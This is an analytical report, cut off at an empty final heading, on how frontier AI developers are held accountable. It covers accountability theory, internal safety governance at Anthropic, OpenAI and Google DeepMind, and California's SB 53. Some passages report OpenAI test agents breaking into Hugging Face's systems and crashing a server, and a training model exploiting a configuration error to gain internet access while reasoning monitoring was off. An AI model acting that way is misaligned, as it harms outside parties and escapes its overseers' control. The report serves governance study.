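# How frontier AI developers are held accountable: bureaucratic, legal, professional, market and political mechanisms

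## What accountability is and how its forms are classified

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples, and several US state laws define the category by the amount of computing power a company uses in training. Such a company has to answer to several groups for its conduct. Its managers report to a board. Regulators and courts can enforce duties against it, other researchers examine its technical claims, customers and investors can take their money elsewhere, and elected politicians can question its executives or change the law. Scholars of public administration and administrative law have spent decades classifying such relationships, mostly those involving government agencies. Their terms apply fairly well to AI companies, with some adjustment.

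The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed and valued the holdings in the Domesday Books. Subjects then accounted to the crown, but citizens now expect those in authority to account to them. The word also became vague. The Dutch public administration scholar Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that people used it for almost anything good in government, from efficiency to integrity, which made it nearly useless for judging whether a given body was accountable.

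### An actor and a forum

Bovens therefore uses a narrow definition, under which a relationship counts as accountability only if it meets seven conditions. There must be (1) an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor is (2) obliged to come forward and (3) explain and justify (4) its own conduct, which takes more than handing over data. The forum can (5) ask questions and (6) pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences.

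Scholars disagree mostly about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the actor must also face the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise it is only providing information on a non-committal basis. The sanction doesn't have to be imposed, and it can be informal. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still obtains redress for people, and because forums sometimes reward actors. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

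The computer engineer Kun (2025) argues more bluntly in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction. He cites clause 61 of Magna Carta, under which the barons were to elect twenty-five of their number as a forum over the king. Any four of them could bring a complaint to him and demand redress, backed by the threat of armed force. Few forums can threaten force, so Bovens's looser wording is more practical for companies. That wording could make the concept too broad, since almost any company can suffer bad publicity for almost anything, but the other conditions narrow it. For example, a hostile headline may hurt a developer, but a developer that feels free to ignore the reporter's questions is not giving the newspaper an account.

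AI governance researchers have largely adopted this definition. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for large language model applications, reduces it to five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and also requires all of them. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes Bovens and adds an adaptation by Wieringa, in which developers and users must justify a system's design, use, decisions and outcomes to forums such as regulators. Kun gives a wider range of forums: a manager reviewing developers' work, voters judging politicians on their AI policies, groups that organise audits and publicise the results, and government regulators. In his account, whoever is responsible for the system answers the forum's questions, although his title is a question about AI itself.

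It can be hard to say who the accountable actor is. Many teams work on a new model before release, and outsiders can rarely tell which of them caused a fault. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways around it. A forum can treat the whole organisation as one actor. It can start at the top and leave each manager to deal with those below. It can hold any one member answerable for everything, which is quick but usually unjust. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does with a doctor. Legal and supervisory forums often choose the organisation because they then don't have to establish who did what. For frontier developers, too, the actor is usually the company.

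### Why publication is not enough

Bovens regards openness as a precondition for accountability, although the two are often equated. Publication can give a forum the information it needs, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine that information.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In the passages quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to publishing, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each category of dangerous capability it tracks, and its reasoning for deploying. It may redact or summarise this information where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

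This undertaking meets some of the seven conditions, but it is doubtful that it meets the rest. There is an actor with conduct to explain, and the promise to give reasons as well as raw data provides at least some justification. However, the audience is the public at large, which is not a forum in Bovens's sense. OpenAI took on the obligation voluntarily and decides for itself what to withhold. A reader who finds the reasoning weak has no right to a reply, and the undertaking attaches no consequence to a poor explanation. The published report becomes part of an accountability relationship only when somebody with standing uses it, such as a legislator who brings it to a hearing or a large customer who raises it before signing a contract.

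The confusion between transparency and accountability extends to research. In *Public accountability*, a survey of the literature, Zumofen (2016) observes that scholars often use indicators of transparency to measure accountability because accountability itself is so complex. He warns that any one-dimensional picture of it will be biased.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation and control. Consultation, in which a company or government asks for opinions before it decides, gives people a say but lacks justification, judgement and consequences. Control is broader and includes orders, financial incentives and laws that steer conduct in advance, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Zumofen adds that a forum usually turns to accountability when it has given up direct control and wants to leave the actor some independence. A developer that needed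 a regulator's permission for every model would be under control, while one that could release models as it saw fit but had to justify its conduct afterwards would be under accountability. In practice the two overlap, because an actor that expects hard questions later will often change its plans now.

### The 1987 grid: inside or outside, tight or loose

Bovens's conditions help to recognise an accountability relationship. A widely used classification of the different kinds comes from Romzek and Dubnick (1987), who developed it in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, a study of the US space agency NASA after the Challenger accident. They started from the observation that a public agency faces diverse expectations from many sides, all of them legitimate, and uses different types of accountability to manage them. The types differ in whether control over the agency comes from inside or outside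 the organisation, and in whether that control is tight or loose.

| | Control from inside | Control from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight control** | Bureaucratic | Legal |
| **Loose control** | Professional | Political |

Imperial's university lecture notes, *Accountability*, describe a different relationship behind each cell. In bureaucratic accountability, a superior sets priorities and closely supervises a subordinate, who follows orders and standard procedures. In legal accountability, an outsider can impose formal sanctions or enforce a contract, and typically also makes the rules that the agency must carry out. In professional accountability, the manager is a layperson who cannot do the expert's work and so defers to the expert's judgement, while the expert expects latitude and accepts responsibility for the result. Political accountability resembles the relationship between a representative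 and constituents, and depends on responsiveness to the constituents' wishes.

The distinction between internal and external checks is older than the grid. Zumofen traces it to a dispute between two professors, Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer, around 1940, when the Roosevelt administration had greatly enlarged the American government. Friedrich trusted professional standards and technical skill. He argued that politicians could hardly assess officials' work, so the useful checks were an official's own conscience and the scrutiny of equally competent colleagues. Finer replied that officials could not be left to decide what the public interest was, that internal checks would end in corruption, and that only the legislature and the political sphere could keep officials responsible. Much of the present argument over whether AI companies can rely on their own safety staff follows the same lines.

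In *Living Accountability*, a published lecture, Romzek (2015) recalled the case that led her to the subject. A regional association for public administration gave a city administrator an award at lunch, and the city commission fired him that evening. He had done well by the standards of his profession and badly by those of the politicians he worked for. The two forums' judgments did not contradict each other, because he had several stakeholders and could not please them all.

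Bergsteiner and Avery (2006), in *Multiple Accountability Relationships Matrix*, criticise a later version of the grid, from 2000, which replaces the degree of control with the degree of autonomy. They object that its labels mix different kinds of things, because "hierarchical" describes a structure, "professional" a level of skill and "legal" a type of rule. In their example, a lawyer in a politically tainted, hierarchical Attorney General's department would fit all four cells. They also call two of the cells logically impossible, on the ground that a person under internal control has high autonomy by definition. That second objection depends on taking "internal" to mean inside the person. On the usual reading, which Zumofen gives, control is internal when the forum and the actor belong to the same organisation, so a nurse under a strict ward manager is subject to control that is both internal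 and tight. The lawyer example is harder to dismiss. It shows that the grid should be used to sort relationships rather than people, since one person or company can stand in all four relationships at once.

Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, enlarged the scheme by adding a third dimension, the direction in which the relationship runs, and by Zumofen's count arrived at twelve categories. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, had cautioned that each type has its own internal logic. For example, shareholders expect executives to be responsive to them, but judges are not supposed to be responsive to politicians and citizens. Evidence that one type of accountability works is therefore poor evidence of whether another does.

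### Mashaw's six questions and three families

The four cells leave no obvious place for customers or investors, which is understandable in a scheme built around a space agency. A framework with room for them comes from administrative law. In *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, Mashaw (2005) argued that disputes about accountability make little progress because people talk about different arrangements without specifying them. He proposed six questions for any arrangement: who is accountable, to whom, about what, through what process, by what standard, and with what effect. He calls a set of answers an accountability regime.

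The answers differ greatly between, for example, judicial review and product markets. In judicial review, public officials are accountable to the people and firms affected by a government decision for whether it was legal. A court judges the decision against the law and may uphold it, annul it or sometimes award compensation. In a product market, producers are accountable to consumers for quality and price. Producers compete for customers, and each customer judges the products by their own preferences and decides whether to buy.

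Mashaw sorts the regimes into three groups. The public governance group contains political, administrative and legal accountability, which correspond closely to three cells in the 1987 grid. The market group contains product, labour and capital markets. The social group contains families, teams and professions, whose members hold one another to shared norms through praise, blame, status and exclusion. In public governance, obligations run mostly from officials to citizens, and judgement comes through formal acts such as votes and court orders. In markets, both sides have obligations, and judgement is the combined result of many uncoordinated decisions.

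He adds that the families overlap. Firms are market actors, but managers direct subordinates inside them much as they would in a government bureau, so accountability within a firm is administrative.

Mashaw (2006), in *Accountability and Institutional Design*, concludes that it is always false to call bureaucrats unaccountable, because everybody answers to somebody for something. Critics who make the charge usually want a different accountability regime, with a different forum or standard. Mashaw also suggests that many such disputes are really about what an institution is for. Likewise, anyone who calls AI companies unaccountable needs to specify to whom and for what. A developer can be thoroughly accountable to its investors for revenue and still owe no account to the people at risk from its models.

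### What changes when the actor is a private company

A government agency exercises delegated power. In a parliamentary system, voters choose representatives, who entrust power to ministers, who in turn direct civil servants, and accountability runs back along the same chain. An AI company's power comes from its investors' capital, its staff and its technology, so no such chain connects it to voters. Mashaw describes the basic principle for public officials as a ban on everything the law does not authorise, whereas market law sets ground rules and otherwise encourages firms to experiment. A legislature can redirect an agency it created, but to change what a company does, it has to pass a law, use the government's power as a customer, or apply pressure. Political accountability is therefore weaker for companies than for agencies.

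The political scientist Richard Mulgan, whom Mashaw quotes at length, raises a more basic objection. He holds that accountability belongs to relations of authority, in which owners or principals have the right to instruct their agents and call them to account. Competition may make a seller responsive to buyers, and it often works better than bureaucratic control, but Mulgan considers this efficiency, not accountability. In his view, calling it accountability hides what the public gives up when a service moves from government to the market. Applied to an AI company, his argument suggests that the company owes an account to its shareholders and owes the public only obedience to the law.

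Under Bovens's definition, many forums are not principals of the actors who answer to them. A judge who hears a case against a company does not own it and has delegated nothing to it, but the company must still explain itself to the judge. Professional tribunals are in the same position. Mashaw adds that regulation is normally a system for making private parties accountable to the state, which stands in for the general public, where the market cannot hold them accountable.

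For comparison, Bergsteiner and Avery map the obligations of a privately run hospital. It has task-related, legal and moral obligations to its shareholders, creditors, suppliers, patients and unions, as well as to professional associations and the government health department. It has only a moral obligation to society at large, and none to watchdog groups. The map is based on the two scholars' judgement, not on measurement, but it does show that owners are only one of many groups to which a regulated company is accountable.

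Mulgan has the stronger argument about product markets, at least in part. Mashaw replies that bosses rarely just give orders and mostly negotiate, so hierarchies and markets differ less than Mulgan supposes. He also notes that Mulgan elsewhere describes the share market as a mechanism of commercial accountability. Both points are fair. But a customer who cancels a subscription asks nothing and hears no explanation, so the cancellation includes only the consequence from the judging that Bovens has in mind. A corporate buyer that demands test results before signing comes much closer to what Bovens describes, as does an investor who questions management.

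Kun gives networking equipment as an example of buyers forcing scrutiny. Manufacturers submit their products to compatibility tests because nobody will buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some devices. He judged in 2025 that neither market pressure nor legal requirements were strong enough to force such scrutiny reliably for AI. Market accountability is therefore best understood as a looser category than the others. It means pressure from customers, investors, insurers, suppliers and workers who can withdraw or change their terms, and it only sometimes includes an account of the developer's conduct.

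### Sorting one decision: the release of a new model

Mashaw and Bovens use the word "administrative" differently. Mashaw uses it for hierarchy within an organisation. Bovens uses it for the outside auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and supervisory authorities that have developed alongside the courts, and he keeps "legal" for the courts themselves. To avoid confusion, this report drops the word and classifies mechanisms by where the power to compel comes from. Courts and agencies that supervise developers under a statute both count as legal accountability, because they enforce binding duties from outside the company. The company's own hierarchy counts as bureaucratic accountability.

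Bovens put supervisory bodies in a separate category because many of them have few powers of their own and depend on a minister or parliament to act on their reports. An AI agency that could only publish recommendations would not fit well in the legal category, because any force it had would be political.

In this report, accountability is professional when experts judge other experts' work by the standards of their field, whether they work inside or outside the developer. This departs from the 1987 grid, which treats professional control as internal, but follows Bovens, who has professional associations and peer review in mind. The definition also covers external evaluators who test a developer's model. Campaign groups count as political, along with voters and politicians, although Bovens places them under a separate "social" heading.

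Suppose a developer trains a model and releases it. The actor is the company in every row below except the first, where it is the staff and managers who prepared the release.

| Type | To whom | About what | Process | Standard | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | Senior managers, the board | Whether staff followed the safety framework | Internal review | The company's own rules | Delay, added safeguards, dismissal |
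| Legal | Regulators under a statute, courts | Whether the release broke a binding duty | Investigation, lawsuit | Statute and precedent | Penalty, damages, court order |
| Professional | Other researchers, external evaluators | Whether the tests support the safety claims | Peer criticism, independent testing | Methods accepted in the field | Loss of standing, revised tests |
| Market | Customers, investors, insurers | Whether the model is worth its price and risk | Negotiation, purchase, renewal | Each party's own interests | Lost sales, costlier capital or cover |
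| Political | Legislators, executive officials, voters | Whether the release is acceptable to the public | Hearings, campaigns, elections | Political acceptability | New laws, lost government contracts |

Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive and can influence the company only through the officials they elect. The mechanisms also differ in speed, since a manager can hold back a release within an hour but a court may take years to rule on one.

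The internal safety group is the hardest body to classify, because its members sit inside the company but their task calls for expertise. OpenAI's framework provides for one, the Safety Advisory Group, which receives reports and makes recommendations on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning. The type of accountability depends on the standard the group applies. The relationship is bureaucratic when the group asks whether a team ran the tests the framework requires, but the group acts as a professional forum when it asks whether those tests were scientifically sound. It may well do both in one meeting. Any power to hold back a launch is also control in Bovens's sense, because it steers a decision that has not yet been made, whereas the team's account concerns testing it has already done.

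OpenAI's employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. That gives people with relevant knowledge a chance to spot a weak argument before or after a release. The provision, as quoted, does not mention any right to an answer if they disagree.

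## Control inside the company: managers, boards and safety frameworks

Inside an AI company, researchers answer to managers, who answer to a board. The company's safety framework contains most of the rules for decisions that involve severe risks. It sets out who gathers the evidence about a new model, who decides whether the model is safe enough, and what the directors see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have arranged these steps differently.

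### From the test results to the decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, in-house specialists assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

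The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board, normally receive the report, the feedback and the decision only after the two executives have given their approval. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only when its argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. A company under competitive pressure would find this argument very convenient, so it makes sense to require approval from more than the two executives.

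Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a release can fall between two reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve that release where the risk assessment is relevant. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Other employees can object to a release but can't block it. At least 200 of them see the full report, and all staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version. Anyone on the staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and at least one director must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. This channel is for breaches, so an employee who thinks everyone followed the rules but reached the wrong conclusion has to rely on the feedback stage.

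At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company makes recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

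OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) now requires a model to pass a safety review at each of three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to customers. However, the company wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves open when either has to be involved.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after the appropriate corporate body has accepted its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The framework's examples of such bodies, which include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, are all part of Google.

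### Trustees, a foundation and a parent company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under the 2023 design of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and gain the power to elect a majority of its directors over time. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy updates that the Trust gained further powers in April. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, approves the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. It still has little influence on any single release, and its main power is choosing directors.

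OpenAI has a more complicated structure because it began as a charity. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out that state's conditions, and Delaware issued a similar statement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in all.

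OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require safeguards, up to halting a release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

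Other conditions give the attorneys general a continuing role. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, members of the nonprofit's board report to the two offices twice a year, and senior people from the company report every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it accepts any restriction on its rights, and the attorneys general can go to court in a dispute. OpenAI's internal hierarchy therefore results partly from a legal settlement, and outsiders can insist that it stay in place.

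It is less clear that the nonprofit acts independently. When OpenAI completed the change, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit and the company have almost the same board members. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that, within a year, the nonprofit would need at least two directors who were not on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). By early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, it still had only one, the committee's chair Zico Kolter. OpenAI had added two directors, but they sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

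The coalition also found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The coalition is not neutral, but it does rate OpenAI as compliant on several conditions, including the committee's power to halt releases.

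The extent of that power is uncertain. The conditions specifically mention stopping a release, but a model can cause harm earlier, during training or testing. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's rights or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet, and has no trust or foundation above it. Its managers answer to Google's chief executive and ultimately to Alphabet's board, which also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes. As a parent, Alphabet has the advantages of long-established audit and compliance departments and enough money to delay a model. But none of these managers or directors has a duty to put a public mission ahead of the company's interests.

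| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board | Company leadership; the nonprofit's safety committee | Internal councils; Google's executives |
| Who can stop a training run | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board | Company leadership; on-call teams after an alert | Google's executives |
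| Who can change the framework | The board, in consultation with the Trust | Management | Google's management |

### Who has said no

A formal power to stop a model may never have been used, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it would work. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a test. They ask every developer to state publicly who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who answers for letting it proceed. A satisfactory reply has to contain four things:

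- an identifiable person with the authority to decide, since a committee or a job title is not enough;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an admission that neither has happened.

They add that a high number of stops doesn't prove that a company is careful. It may mean that supervisors are alert, or that too many problems get through the earlier checks.

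OpenAI has the best record on the last item. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said the committee had also asked for more information many other times, that some of those requests had caused delays, and that the company had not pushed back. Neither the models nor the reasons are public.

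A bigger interruption followed in the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a different model, Astra, which was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the Preparedness Framework required it.

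Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for deployment, and the largest planned run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused any part of development over safety before. Not For Private Gain says the largest run restarted on August 28.

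A model in training exploited a configuration error on September 20 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded with another halt, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure, also described a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

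OpenAI can therefore give dates and numbers, and it has used its power to stop an activity. But its announcements attribute the decisions to the company as a whole, not to named people. Under a rule it introduced in August, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule is clear, but it does not specify who makes the final decision. Most of the evidence also comes from OpenAI itself. Kolter's testimony, which became public only because of a lawsuit, is an exception.

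Anthropic does better on identifying who decides. Its policy gives the decision to two posts, one of them held by a well-known person, the chief executive Dario Amodei. The policy also has precise dates, but its numbers cover procedure, such as how many employees see a report, and not how many decisions changed after an objection. Neither the policy's changelog nor Anthropic's log of updates contains a case of someone using the policy to stop a release or a training run. If there has been none, Rosenbacke and colleagues would want the company to say so openly. Google DeepMind's framework identifies councils as the decision-makers, which is the kind of answer the test is meant to exclude.

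### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company writes and interprets its own safety framework and can change it, whereas in most forms of accountability someone else sets the standard. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated the measures the company will take regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In Version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace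 and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework firmly commits the company to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, in which case it must match them. Neither applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic has written that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it isn't bound to.

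The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, cautiously welcomed the rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argued that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't keep. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. But the rewrite also removed a fairly clear standard that directors and employees could use to object to a release. The new policy mostly obliges the company to explain its reasoning.

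OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The revision, which OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers.

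In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California and EU law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first because it lacks the rule on stopping development at the Critical level and makes outside testing optional. OpenAI says the two documents work together and that the older one covers practices beyond what the law requires. The distinction matters because a breach of the newer document can bring a penalty in California. Various executives may propose changes to it, and the legal department manages the process. The nonprofit's safety committee sees material changes "for oversight", but its approval isn't a stated requirement. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board must approve every change to the company's policy.

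How a company interprets its safety policy can matter as much as how it revises it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found, among other lapses, that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily, but the company had judged its own breach and then relaxed the rule it broke. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that such judgements had become more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

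OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a company can also interpret its rules strictly, since it acted on a capability that it could not rule out. But the Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before a model reached that level, and instead had to work them out while the model was in development. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

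### Many hands and inside knowledge

The July incident also illustrates the problem of many hands. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. According to Not For Private Gain, staff traced suspicious activity to a security evaluation on June 27 and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. It seems that several people each dealt with a small part of the problem and nobody was responsible for putting the parts together. It is not publicly known whether any of this reached the safety committee at the time.

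In theory, an organisation might benefit from this. *No One to Blame* borrows the term "accountability sink" for a structure, such as a dense bureaucracy, that absorbs blame and leaves no one to answer for a decision. It also cites research arguing that some organisations exploit the absence of accountability. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so deliberately, and ordinary confusion would explain the delay just as well.

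In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Engineers may pay more attention to safety when it is part of their own job, but such a move makes it harder for board members to know whom to question.

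Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies write a record of every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse the decision, and someone would add the outcome later. It would cover early decisions, such as which incidents to treat as minor, so it would have shown who gave the advice of June 27.

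The named person could become a scapegoat for a failure with many causes. They argue that any later review should judge the quality of the decision, not its result, because otherwise people will avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. They accept that theory cannot show that the record or their other proposals would work.

Developers can reply that only insiders have the information in time to act, and this is largely true. No court or regulator could respond to an alert within 30 minutes, and outsiders often don't know that a model exists until the company announces it. Friedrich made a similar argument about civil servants in 1940. Even proposals for outside scrutiny, such as embedded evaluators, usually put the outsiders inside the company.

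OpenAI had access to the information, but it took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. The monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning was not running on the evaluations involved. It makes sense to let engineers stop a run without asking permission, because speed matters then, but in the review afterwards there is time for somebody else to read the logs.

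## Statutes and regulators: publish, report, be audited

The law now partly governs the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 reuse most of its wording. The European Union's AI Act is older and much broader, but it includes rules for companies that supply general-purpose models. All of these laws require developers to explain in writing how they deal with severe risks, and a public authority can seek a penalty if the explanation is missing or misleading.

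### The cycle under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The civil penalty and most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would therefore not face the penalty.

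A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework describes the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

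Each new or substantially modified model then needs a transparency report. Every frontier developer must list basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

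The developer can publish this report on the day of release, so officials may have no chance to read it beforehand. A model that only the company's own staff use needs no report, because the duty begins when the developer makes the model available to others. However, a large developer must still send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

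Developers must also notify Cal OES of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES runs a portal for risk summaries and incident reports, including reports from the public, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

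The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't comply with its own framework. A false statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

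### An enforceable promise with voluntary content

The duty to comply with the framework is the biggest change from the voluntary system. Before 2026, a company that skipped a test promised in its framework mainly risked embarrassment. California can now penalize the company for skipping the test or for misleadingly claiming to have run it. In terms of Mashaw's six questions, SB 53 changes who judges the company, because a court can now enforce the framework, but it largely keeps the standard, which the company wrote for itself.

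SB 53 does not specify where a capability threshold should lie, which tests are good enough, or how much risk is acceptable. A developer also doesn't need permission to weaken its framework. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, the act required it only to publish the new version and justify the changes.

This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a promise to test "regularly" is harder to break than a promise to run a named test every three months. OpenAI's framework for California and the EU, which critics consider weaker than its older one, is consistent with this incentive but doesn't prove that the incentive influenced it. New York's wording is slightly stricter. A developer there has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas in California it has to describe how it "approaches" each one.

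The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves a lot out. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and did $10 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines but use the same definition, so they don't require developers to report any additional types of events.

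### How the four sets of rules compare

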